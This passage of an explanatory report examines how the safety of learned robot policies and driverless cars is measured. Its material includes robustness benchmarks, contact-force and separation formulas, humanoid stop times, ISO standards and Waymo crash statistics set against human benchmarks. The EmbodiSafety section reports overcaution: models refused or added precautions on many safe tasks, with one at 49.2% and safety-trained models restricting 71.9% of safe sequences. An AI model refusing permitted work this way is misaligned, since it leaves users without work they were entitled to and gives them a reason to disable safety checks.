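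A newer model does better. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives results for ABot-M0, which succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard LIBERO trials (96.75%) and in 8,027 of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus trials (80.03%) without further training. Its success rate depended heavily on what the testers changed:

| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | 60.8% |
| Camera viewpoint | 65.7% |
| Object layout | 79.1% |
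| Wording of the instruction | 83.9% |
| Background texture | 94.1% |
| Lighting | 94.9% |

The camera figure comes from 1,599 trials, so sampling error is about two percentage points either way. The wording figure is harder to interpret because a policy that ignores its instructions also does well when only the wording changes.

One group of tasks in the same data shows that a perfect score in standard trials can be a poor guide to performance under other conditions. ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 standard trials of the "Object" group, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate under those conditions at 0.6%. When the testers varied the conditions, it failed 418 of 2,518 trials, or 16.6%, more than 25 times that bound.

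*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) covers problems that a working robot is likely to meet, such as a blocked camera view or a delay between command and movement. The seven models tested kept on average only 33% of their normal success rate when something blocked the view, 48% when their actions were delayed, and 78% when a distracting object was added. A higher normal score did not always mean a more robust model. CogACT succeeded slightly less often than AVA-VLA in normal conditions (94% against 95%) but more often in altered ones (58% against 50%).

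Clutter separated three policies for two-armed robots even more sharply in *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The table gives the successes in 54 trials per task across two cluttered scenes:

| Task | DMAT | IDP3 | DiTFlow3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Wiping a vase | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Pouring beans | 35 | 7 | 14 |

DMAT, the policy the paper introduces, clearly performed best, but its 32 successes at picking and placing are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 71%. It succeeded in 62% of all 459 trials with changed lighting, clutter or unfamiliar objects.

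*RoboArena* (2025), which compares general-purpose policies on real robots at several sites, reports that one of their main strengths is working under varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. The policies had more trouble with tools, cloth and tasks that required understanding what an object was for. Differences in training data probably explain much of why *LIBERO-Plus* found greater sensitivity to surroundings. A policy trained on many rooms and camera positions is less likely to meet an unfamiliar one than a policy trained in a few simulated scenes. Distribution shift therefore depends on both the workplace and the training data, and a deployer cannot judge its size from the workplace alone.

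### Why training misses rare dangers

More varied data helps least with rare dangers, because training usually adjusts a network to reduce its average error. If a million training images include ten of a worker crouching behind a pallet, getting all ten wrong lowers the network's accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points, and almost any improvement on ordinary images would outweigh that loss. The same problem affects testing. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) call it the curse of rarity in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*.

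Developers can create more examples of rare dangers in simulation, but simulated friction, cameras and people differ from real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tested a policy on some objects both in reality and in simulation, and on further objects in simulation only. The paired trials show how far the simulator can be trusted, and the extra simulated trials can then narrow the confidence interval. This works best when success in simulation closely tracks success in reality. The researchers had to treat their 120 objects as representative of everything the robot might handle, because no sufficiently large collection of real objects with simulated copies existed.

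People's behavior around the robot can also change after the trial. A picker who has seen the warehouse robot stop a thousand times may start stepping in front of it to save a few seconds. If pickers do this ten times as often as they did during the trial, the risk from that situation is ten times as high, even though the robot and its software are the same. Observing laboratory volunteers for an hour therefore gives little indication of how workers will behave after a year with the robot.

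Open-ended instructions also give testers more to cover. A conventional machine accepts a fixed list of commands, while a robot with a language model accepts any sentence, including a mistaken or incomplete one. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six versions of vision-language-action models in simulation with empty, neutral, nonsensical, impossible and wrong-task instructions. With two versions of the robot model GR00T, the instruction affected which task the robot carried out but not whether it started moving, so it moved even when the task was impossible.

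The researchers then tried three remedies. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six. A gate held the robot still when its first planned movements nearly matched those for an empty instruction, and this worked on non-task inputs in five of the six. Extra training prevented the robot from completing tasks nobody had asked for, but it didn't reliably keep the robot motionless, and the robot still started moving when given impossible instructions. A worker who reaches into the robot's space because no task is running could be hit by such a movement.

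### Whether models recognise physical danger

Some robots use a general AI model to interpret the scene and decide what to do, while other software controls the motors. Researchers can test the model separately by giving it a situation and checking its response.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based the tests in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* on injury reports from US hospitals. On average, the leading models of September 2025 identified the likely type of injury from a written description 92.3% of the time. They did worse at judging how an action would change the risk, and worse still on video, where GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower than on text. When asked to point to objects that a robot could safely handle within its stated limits, such as a maximum load, models broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

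The same researchers asked models to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury shown on video. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. The warehouse robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, covers 75 centimetres in half a second. Smaller, faster models generally scored lower on the tests, which is a problem because robots often need a model that runs on board without delay.

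More recently, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on 1,092 single images and 540 short sequences in *EmbodiSafety*. A model had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or add precautions. In the sequences, it could also correct a failure itself or call a person. To pass, it had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on both parts, passing 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra passed 55.8% and 57.2%. Only a minority of these failures involved carrying out a harmful request. Opus 5.5 never simply carried one out, but it was unnecessarily cautious on 49.2% of the safe tasks in the single images. Such caution gives users a reason to switch the checks off, as does a scanner that halts a robot too often.

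The zero for harmful requests counts only cases in which the model chose to proceed without any restriction. In the sequences, Opus 5.5 did not choose refusal for 20.3% of the harmful requests, for example when it selected a different cautious response. The published percentages imply 79 harmful requests, so even a count of zero would be compatible with an underlying rate of up to 3.7%.

Models built specifically for robots were often much worse. RoboBrain 2.0-7B chose to proceed with 83.5% of the harmful requests in the sequences. Extra safety training cut this error to zero in two small Qwen models, but they then restricted 71.9% of the safe sequences. The larger model also called a person more often when it could have corrected the problem itself, with the rate rising from 7.1% to 55.6%.

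A model that identifies a hazard may still propose an unsafe plan. When GPT-6 Astra correctly decided that a task in a sequence needed precautions and identified the risk, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time. The pass mark was lenient, since a model needed to name only half of the precautions on the reference list. The images were computer-generated because staging such hazards would be dangerous, and no robot acted on the answers.

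In tests where a policy acts, an incompetent policy can look safe because it fails to complete the dangerous task, as *HazardArena* (2026) points out. Better motor skills would then make the same policy more dangerous, even with no change in its judgement. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) uses household tasks that cannot be finished safely and whose hazard is revealed by the scene rather than the wording, so the only correct behaviour is not to carry out the task.

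*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several policies that avoided a prohibited task when starting from the beginning still completed it when they took over partway through. A robot that won't start pouring hot water near a child may therefore keep pouring if the child walks up after it has started. A test that gives instructions only at the start would miss this failure.

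### A proposal for probabilistic guarantees

He and colleagues want developers to replace unsupported test results with a proof that the residual risk is below a stated threshold θ. They define a scenario x as a sequence of events, and set f(x) to 1 if the system is unsafe in it and 0 if it is safe. Residual risk is the average of f(x) over the scenarios the machine encounters in use. They do not ask for a proof of complete safety, which would require f(x) to be 0 in every scenario, because they consider that impractical for robots and cars in complex surroundings.

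The proposed proof divides the scenarios into two groups. For some, mathematical methods may be able to show that the system is always safe. An example might be an empty aisle in which a speed limiter keeps the robot below walking pace. Developers sample the remaining scenarios in simulation and have to show that

measured failure rate + sampling error + robot error + environment error < θ

The robot error covers differences between the simulated and real robot, and the environment error covers differences between the simulated and real surroundings.

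Suppose 20 out of a million simulated picks are unsafe. The measured rate is 2 per 100,000, and sampling error adds about 1 more. If inaccuracies in the simulated robot could add 3 per 100,000 and inaccuracies in the simulated surroundings could add 10, the total is 16 per 100,000. He and colleagues cite a threshold of 10 per 100,000 items for robots that handle objects, so this robot would not pass. Ten million more simulations would not help much, because they would reduce only the sampling error.

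The guarantee therefore assumes that developers can put an upper limit on the two simulation errors, which is the hardest part for rare events. If workers crouch behind pallets 40 times a year in reality but 20 times in the model, that difference alone could make the real risk nearly double the simulated one. He and colleagues acknowledge that measuring these errors remains difficult. Testing real robots would avoid them, but showing a failure rate below 10 per 100,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, more than ten times as many as in either of the large hardware studies described above.

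To account for people who react to the machine, He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst behaviour that is still reasonable. A developer might assume, for example, that pickers always try to cross in front of the robot. This makes the proof more cautious, but somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as reasonable. The threshold for acceptable risk is also a social choice. For driverless cars, they give the example of a crash rate that half of the people in a survey would accept.

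The proposal is presented as a roadmap for research. It is useful mainly because it identifies the evidence a developer would need, but it does not supply that evidence.

### Stopping before contact

Machine builders can instead accept that the learned component will sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted, and rely on separate safeguards to limit the harm. Two methods are common where people work close to robots.

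Speed-and-separation monitoring slows or stops a robot as a person approaches. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the required distance, which add up to

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. The first term is how far the person moves during both periods. The second is how far the robot moves before braking begins, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand reaching past the point of detection. The last two terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

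The researchers used a speed of 0.8 metres per second for the person and 0.3 for a small robot arm that takes 0.08 seconds to react and another 0.15 to stop. They set C at 8 centimetres and each measurement error at 2 centimetres. If the arm slows at a constant rate, the required distance S is about 35 centimetres, more than half of which is the distance the person covers before the arm stops. At 1.6 metres per second, the standard assumption for a walking person, S rises to about 53 centimetres.

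A controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest safe speed at a given distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives this as

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² − 2a(C − S)) − aT_r − v_h

where a is the robot's braking deceleration, S is the current distance and the measurement errors are left out. With a walking person, the same reaction time and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the arm may move at 0.74 metres per second when the person is a metre away and 0.31 at half a metre. At about 21 centimetres it has to stand still.

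The calculation doesn't involve the learned component, but it depends on the sensor detecting the person, the person moving no faster than assumed and the brakes working as specified. If the distance comes from a neural network that has to recognise people in a camera image, the safeguard is no longer separate, because it would be prone to the same errors it is meant to protect against.

### Limiting the force of contact

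Some jobs require a person and a robot to work within reach of each other. Power-and-force limiting allows contact but limits how hard it can be. Engineers distinguish transient contact, in which the robot strikes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps or crushes a body part that cannot (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

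The model treats the struck body part as a mass m_h behind a spring of stiffness k. When the spring has absorbed the impact, it holds energy F²/2k, where F is the peak force. The energy available is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed and μ combines the two masses: 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed for a force limit F_max:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

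Suppose a robot with an effective moving mass of 10 kilograms strikes a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If the limit for a brief blow is 280 newtons, the robot may move at up to 1.36 metres per second. A robot with ten times the moving mass could still move at 1.32 metres per second, because the light hand is pushed aside.

A hand lying on a table can't move away, so it has to absorb all of the robot's energy. With a clamping limit of 140 newtons, the 10-kilogram robot may move at only 0.16 metres per second, and the 100-kilogram robot at only 0.05. An integrator who overlooks one place where a hand can be trapped could therefore set the speed more than eight times too high. The robot must also stop pushing once it makes contact, since its motors could otherwise keep raising the force.

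The limits draw on experiments in which researchers pressed a probe against different parts of volunteers' bodies with gradually increasing pressure, and each volunteer reported when it began to hurt. Pain starts before injury in most healthy adults, so a limit near the pain threshold leaves some margin. It is less certain how well such limits protect a child, a frail person or somebody with reduced sensation.

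The current standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. Hartmann and colleagues report that it also requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures of contact. Measuring is better than relying on the formula alone because it can reveal a hard edge or an unexpectedly heavy gripper, but it covers only the contact points and postures that the integrator chose.

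### Harm that speed and force limits leave over

Both methods work best against blunt impacts. A push of 100 newtons spread over 5 square centimetres of skin produces a pressure of 20 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through a blade edge touching 0.01 square centimetres produces 10,000. The contact model does not account for heat. In its introduction to ISO 10218-2, ISO (2025) contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. A robot could carry either at the same permitted speed.

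Limiting a robot's speed also doesn't limit how fast a dropped load falls. A 5-kilogram part that slips from a gripper 1.5 metres above the floor reaches the ground at about 5.4 metres per second, with roughly 74 joules of energy. The 10-kilogram robot in the example above has about 9 joules at its permitted speed. A load also adds to the robot's moving mass while it is being carried, so the calculated contact limits no longer hold if a robot running a learned policy picks up something heavier than the integrator planned for.

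Stopping a robot doesn't necessarily end the danger for someone who is already trapped. An arm that holds its position after losing power can keep a hand pinned to a table, which is one reason ISO 10218-2 has sections on moving a robot without drive power. Sensors also have blind spots, such as the space above the warehouse robot's low scanning plane. A light curtain, which detects anything crossing a row of beams, can detect a person walking into a robot's work area but may no longer detect them once they are past the beams, so someone has to check the area before restarting the robot.

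Other harms involve no dangerous movement. He and colleagues mention a robot that heats a metal bowl in a microwave oven and may start a fire. It could do this slowly, gently and far from anyone. A robot could also hand hot coffee to a child or put a bucket of water beside electrical equipment. A scanner or force limiter cannot detect these mistakes, so preventing them depends on the learned component choosing safe actions, on rules that keep certain objects away from the robot, or on supervision. Separate safeguards can therefore limit injuries from impact fairly well, but not every harm that a learned robot can cause.

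### Robots that fall when power is cut

An emergency stop cuts the power on most machines. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so its safe state depends on software that keeps it balanced. Ding, Cui and two other Siemens engineers studied this problem in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), using a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. They fitted a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller that sent stop commands to the robot by radio.

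Engineers know how to assess most of this chain. In the conventional emergency stop that Ding and colleagues used as a reference, two switches cut the power, and together they are expected to fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. On the humanoid, the balancing software and the ordinary computer that receives the command take the place of these switches. No failure rate exists for that part, so nobody can calculate one for the whole chain.

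The robot also takes much longer to stop than a small arm. The mechanical stop alone took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, depending partly on whether one foot was in the air. Braking too abruptly could make the robot fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with the radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds that they measured. Their settings allow a delay of up to 192 milliseconds, which would bring the sum of the listed times to nearly 1.3 seconds.

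In 1.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the work area. The light curtain would have to stand at least that far from the hazard, plus extra distance for a reaching hand and for the robot's movement towards the person. Slower walking or a physical barrier would help, but both reduce the flexibility that makes a humanoid attractive.

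To test a loss of communication, the engineers interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, but this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The engineers had not yet measured how the stopping distance changes with walking speed, and they did not claim that the whole system met the safety level its certified parts were designed for.

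### What the safety standards cover

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218-2 in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). This edition includes most of the requirements for robots working next to people from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO still lists that specification as published but due for revision (ISO, 2016). The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be judged safe for working with people.

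Hartmann and colleagues describe the methods of the earlier specification as now mandatory, but this is less true of its numbers. In the new edition's contents list, the annex on separation distance is normative (binding), while the annexes on contact limits and the measuring procedure are only informative. The standard also excludes applications open to the public and hazards from the movement of robots mounted on mobile platforms. A warehouse robot with an arm therefore needs another standard for its driving, and the contact limits were not written for members of the public, such as shoppers.

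ISO is still preparing a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, for humanoids and other robots that have to balance. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, when consultation on the draft begins. The draft covers only industrial workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into applications.

ISO 13482 covers service robots in homes, shops and other non-industrial settings. The 2014 edition remains in place until ISO publishes its replacement. In June 2026, ISO listed the final draft of the new edition at stage 50.00, registered for formal approval. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

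China's industry ministry opened a consultation, running from 3 to 9 December, on plans for nine mandatory national standards, according to the Xinhua news agency report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). They include standards for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoid robots, and one on ethical design that would require a humanoid to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The consultation is about whether to draft these standards, so manufacturers have no new limits to test against yet.

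## Injury and crash records from machines in use

People behave more freely around working machines than in a laboratory, so injury and crash records can capture dangers that trials miss. But a count of injuries means little without the exposure, which is how much the machines operated during the period counted. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew and drove many more miles, while the rate per mile fell.

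Crashes involving driverless cars are better documented than injuries from any other machine that works near people. US operators have to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Robot manufacturers and employers rarely publish anything comparable.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same places:

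| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury figures correspond to about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The last row corresponds to only three crashes, against an expected 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

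Bystanders seem to have benefited at least as much as people in cars. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected, and 9 that injured cyclists, against 65 expected. At least for injuries, the good overall total does not hide a worse outcome for pedestrians, which was Koopman and Widen's concern. Rear-end collisions improved least, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected, and now make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

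Most Waymo crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag appear to involve another driver hitting the Waymo. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, covers 78 such crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The descriptions came from Waymo's own crash reports, so they are not a neutral account of who was to blame.

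### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts with police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where Waymo operates. Analysts count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then make three adjustments, each of which can change the result considerably.

Crash rates depend on whether an analyst counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo rightly counts crashed vehicles in the human data, because a robotaxi fleet's record covers only the fleet's own cars and miles. Across the United States in 2022, this raises the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who used the lower rate would make a robotaxi fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is compared with human drivers.

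Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, including 32% of crashes with injuries, according to a federal estimate. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 to correct for this raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. The correction uses a national average, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo applies no correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those two comparisons than they are.

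The last adjustment is for location. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. The benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does three-fifths of its driving there should be 4.4. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would be above the plain average but well below the weighted one. Waymo weights the human data this way, using small areas of each city.

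Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but nobody can adjust for time of day because traffic volumes come as annual averages. None of the five areas has much snow. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) also reports from state data that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles. An empty car has nobody in it to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Empty miles can't explain most of the gap, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

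The average driver may be the wrong comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The draft UN rules use a higher standard, a competent and careful driver. Waymo uses a model of an alert, unimpaired driver to assess its software, but can't turn it into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and unimpaired.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on Waymo's crash comparison. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% against drivers of recent car models, so the safety equipment in newer cars explains little of the difference. Waymo's researchers have published the crash comparison in peer-reviewed papers covering 7.1 million and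 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data behind the current figures. But Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage, so an outside study would be valuable.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, released such a study in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) handled unreported crashes differently, by removing the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported.

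The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 because the incident did not happen on a public road, was not a crash (a car running over small debris, for example) or happened while a person was driving. They excluded two more that lacked a usable description, which left 736 crashes across all companies.

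The three researchers then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

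The resulting rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. Results by city varied:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
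| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result doesn't show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. The IIHS press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the difference as 4%. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures for those miles show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

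The 25 crashes in San Francisco are enough to show some improvement, but it looks much smaller than elsewhere. The choice of comparison area probably explains much of this. During the study, Waymo drove mainly in the city of San Francisco, while the institute's human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Human drivers in that wider area had 1.27 reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, or about 4.6 without its correction for unreported crashes, which is still more than three times the institute's figure. Most of the remaining gap must come from where and how the two groups of analysts counted human driving.

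Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the company's own benchmark but only 47% below the institute's human rate. Waymo's method is better suited to the question because it compares driving on similar streets. The size of the reduction clearly depends far more on the benchmark than on sampling error, but at least for injuries, Waymo's rate is lower with either benchmark.

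### How much the study depends on judgement

Teoh and colleagues name the subjective reading of crash descriptions as perhaps the study's main limitation. The published counts allow a rough check of how much it matters. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and the answer changes with the number that an analyst keeps:

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
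|---|---|---|---|
| Only those marked "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | −88% |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | −68% |
| The same, plus 16% of those marked "no" | 113 | 2.26 | −44% |
| All of them | 372 | 7.4 | +83% |

The third row is more relevant than the last, which unfairly compares every robotaxi scrape with only those human crashes that reached the police. To check their coding, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal records and found them in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". They took this as evidence that their method was, if anything, biased against robotaxis.

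The totals, however, suggest that the coding may be less conservative than the researchers believed. The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. Adding the other two groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Police involvement isn't the same as a police report, though, and robotaxi companies may call the police more readily than private drivers do. Waymo would still come out well ahead if 16% of its "no" crashes were added back.

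The breakdown by crash type is useful where the numbers are large enough. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be from about 60% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later data on cyclists, with 9 injury crashes against 65 expected, are much stronger evidence.

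The study also could not match the roads exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Some of the human mileage figures for Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error in the underlying data, but the researchers found that this did not alter the overall result. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty when they crashed.

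The federal crash-reporting system exists mainly to help the regulator find defects, and companies don't have to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues found several records for one crash, with nothing to indicate which was the most complete. Companies had also blacked out some descriptions, partly or wholly. The records did not show whether a remote worker was steering the car or only advising it, and their injury categories differ from those the police use. A rule change in June 2025 removed many trivial incidents, but the researchers think reading every description by hand will be unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS quoted its president, David Harkey, as saying the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

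### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. If they had not, 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound on their fatal crash rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is almost exactly the US death rate of 1.09 used by Kalra and Paddock, who calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that a fleet's rate was no higher.

At least two deaths in crashes involving a Waymo fall within the period. In January 2025, a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to the incident-tracking website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI. Another death, in Dallas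 in August 2026, falls outside both the period and the five areas. A vehicle hit a pedestrian and pushed him into a Waymo, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. The Waymo was empty and had slowed to about 5 miles per hour, and police blamed nobody, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

With two fatal crashes, the upper bound comes from solving

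e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2) = 0.05

This gives x = 6.30. Dividing that by 271.3 million miles gives a bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the bound for a clean record.

The Insurance Institute's data provide a closer comparison than the national figure of 1.09, which counts people killed rather than vehicles involved and includes freeways and country roads. Human drivers in the four urban areas, off the freeways, had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's distance would have about six on average, and would have two or fewer by chance only about 6% of the time. The evidence therefore favours Waymo but narrowly misses the usual 95% standard, and one more fatal crash in the records would weaken it considerably.

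Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately. It points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the original crashes all came from human driving, so they can't include a fatal mistake that only a machine would make.

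Estimating deaths from serious injuries is also unreliable. In the human benchmarks, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal. Waymo has had about three crashes of that severity. If they include both deaths, as the definitions imply unless a police report was missing, the proportion is two in three. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be chance, but an estimate that assumed the human proportion could be very wrong.

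### Involvement, fault and changing software

None of the three fatal crashes seems to have begun with a mistake by a Waymo. However, an analyst who excludes blameless crashes from the Waymo record must also exclude them from the human rate of 2.2, which includes drivers who were hit while stopped at a red light. Treating the fleet's record as zero would mean using the lower bound of 1.1. If half of the human involvements were the driver's own fault, the human rate would also fall to 1.1, and the fleet's advantage would disappear. Comparing all involvements for both is cruder but fairer, and it avoids having to decide who was at fault.

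Counts of crash involvement can miss crashes that a vehicle contributes to without being hit. Understanding AI describes one from October 2025, when a Waymo that could not continue stopped in a freeway lane. Over two minutes later, a car trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing hit the Waymo, so the crash falls outside Waymo's comparison with human drivers. That comparison leaves out Waymos that were not hit because police data on human drivers normally omit such vehicles. This treats both groups the same way, but it excludes a kind of harm that may be more common with driverless cars. The figures would also omit the blocked fire engines that Koopman and Widen discuss.

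Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still too small to analyse. Freeways have higher speeds and fewer junctions and pedestrians, so their crash patterns are different. A good record on city streets therefore provides little evidence about the safety of a service that uses freeways.

Software changes are a harder problem because Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions. More than half of those miles were driven after September 2025, when the total was 127 million, so the figures mostly describe recent versions. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles through March, which leaves about 50 million for the three months to June. Even with no fatal crashes, those three months alone would put the upper bound on the fatal crash rate at about 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

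Waymo's mileage is growing quickly. When the company provided about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. A robotaxi company could plausibly test a claim about deaths within the life of one major software generation, though not before release.

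### Other robotaxi operators

No other US operator publishes enough mileage for a similar calculation. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes by Cruise, which has since closed, and 10 by Zoox that a person might have reported to the police, but they could not turn either number into a rate. A higher share of Cruise's crashes were of this kind (35%, against 18% for Waymo), but a company that had fewer trivial scrapes would also have a higher share, so this doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often.

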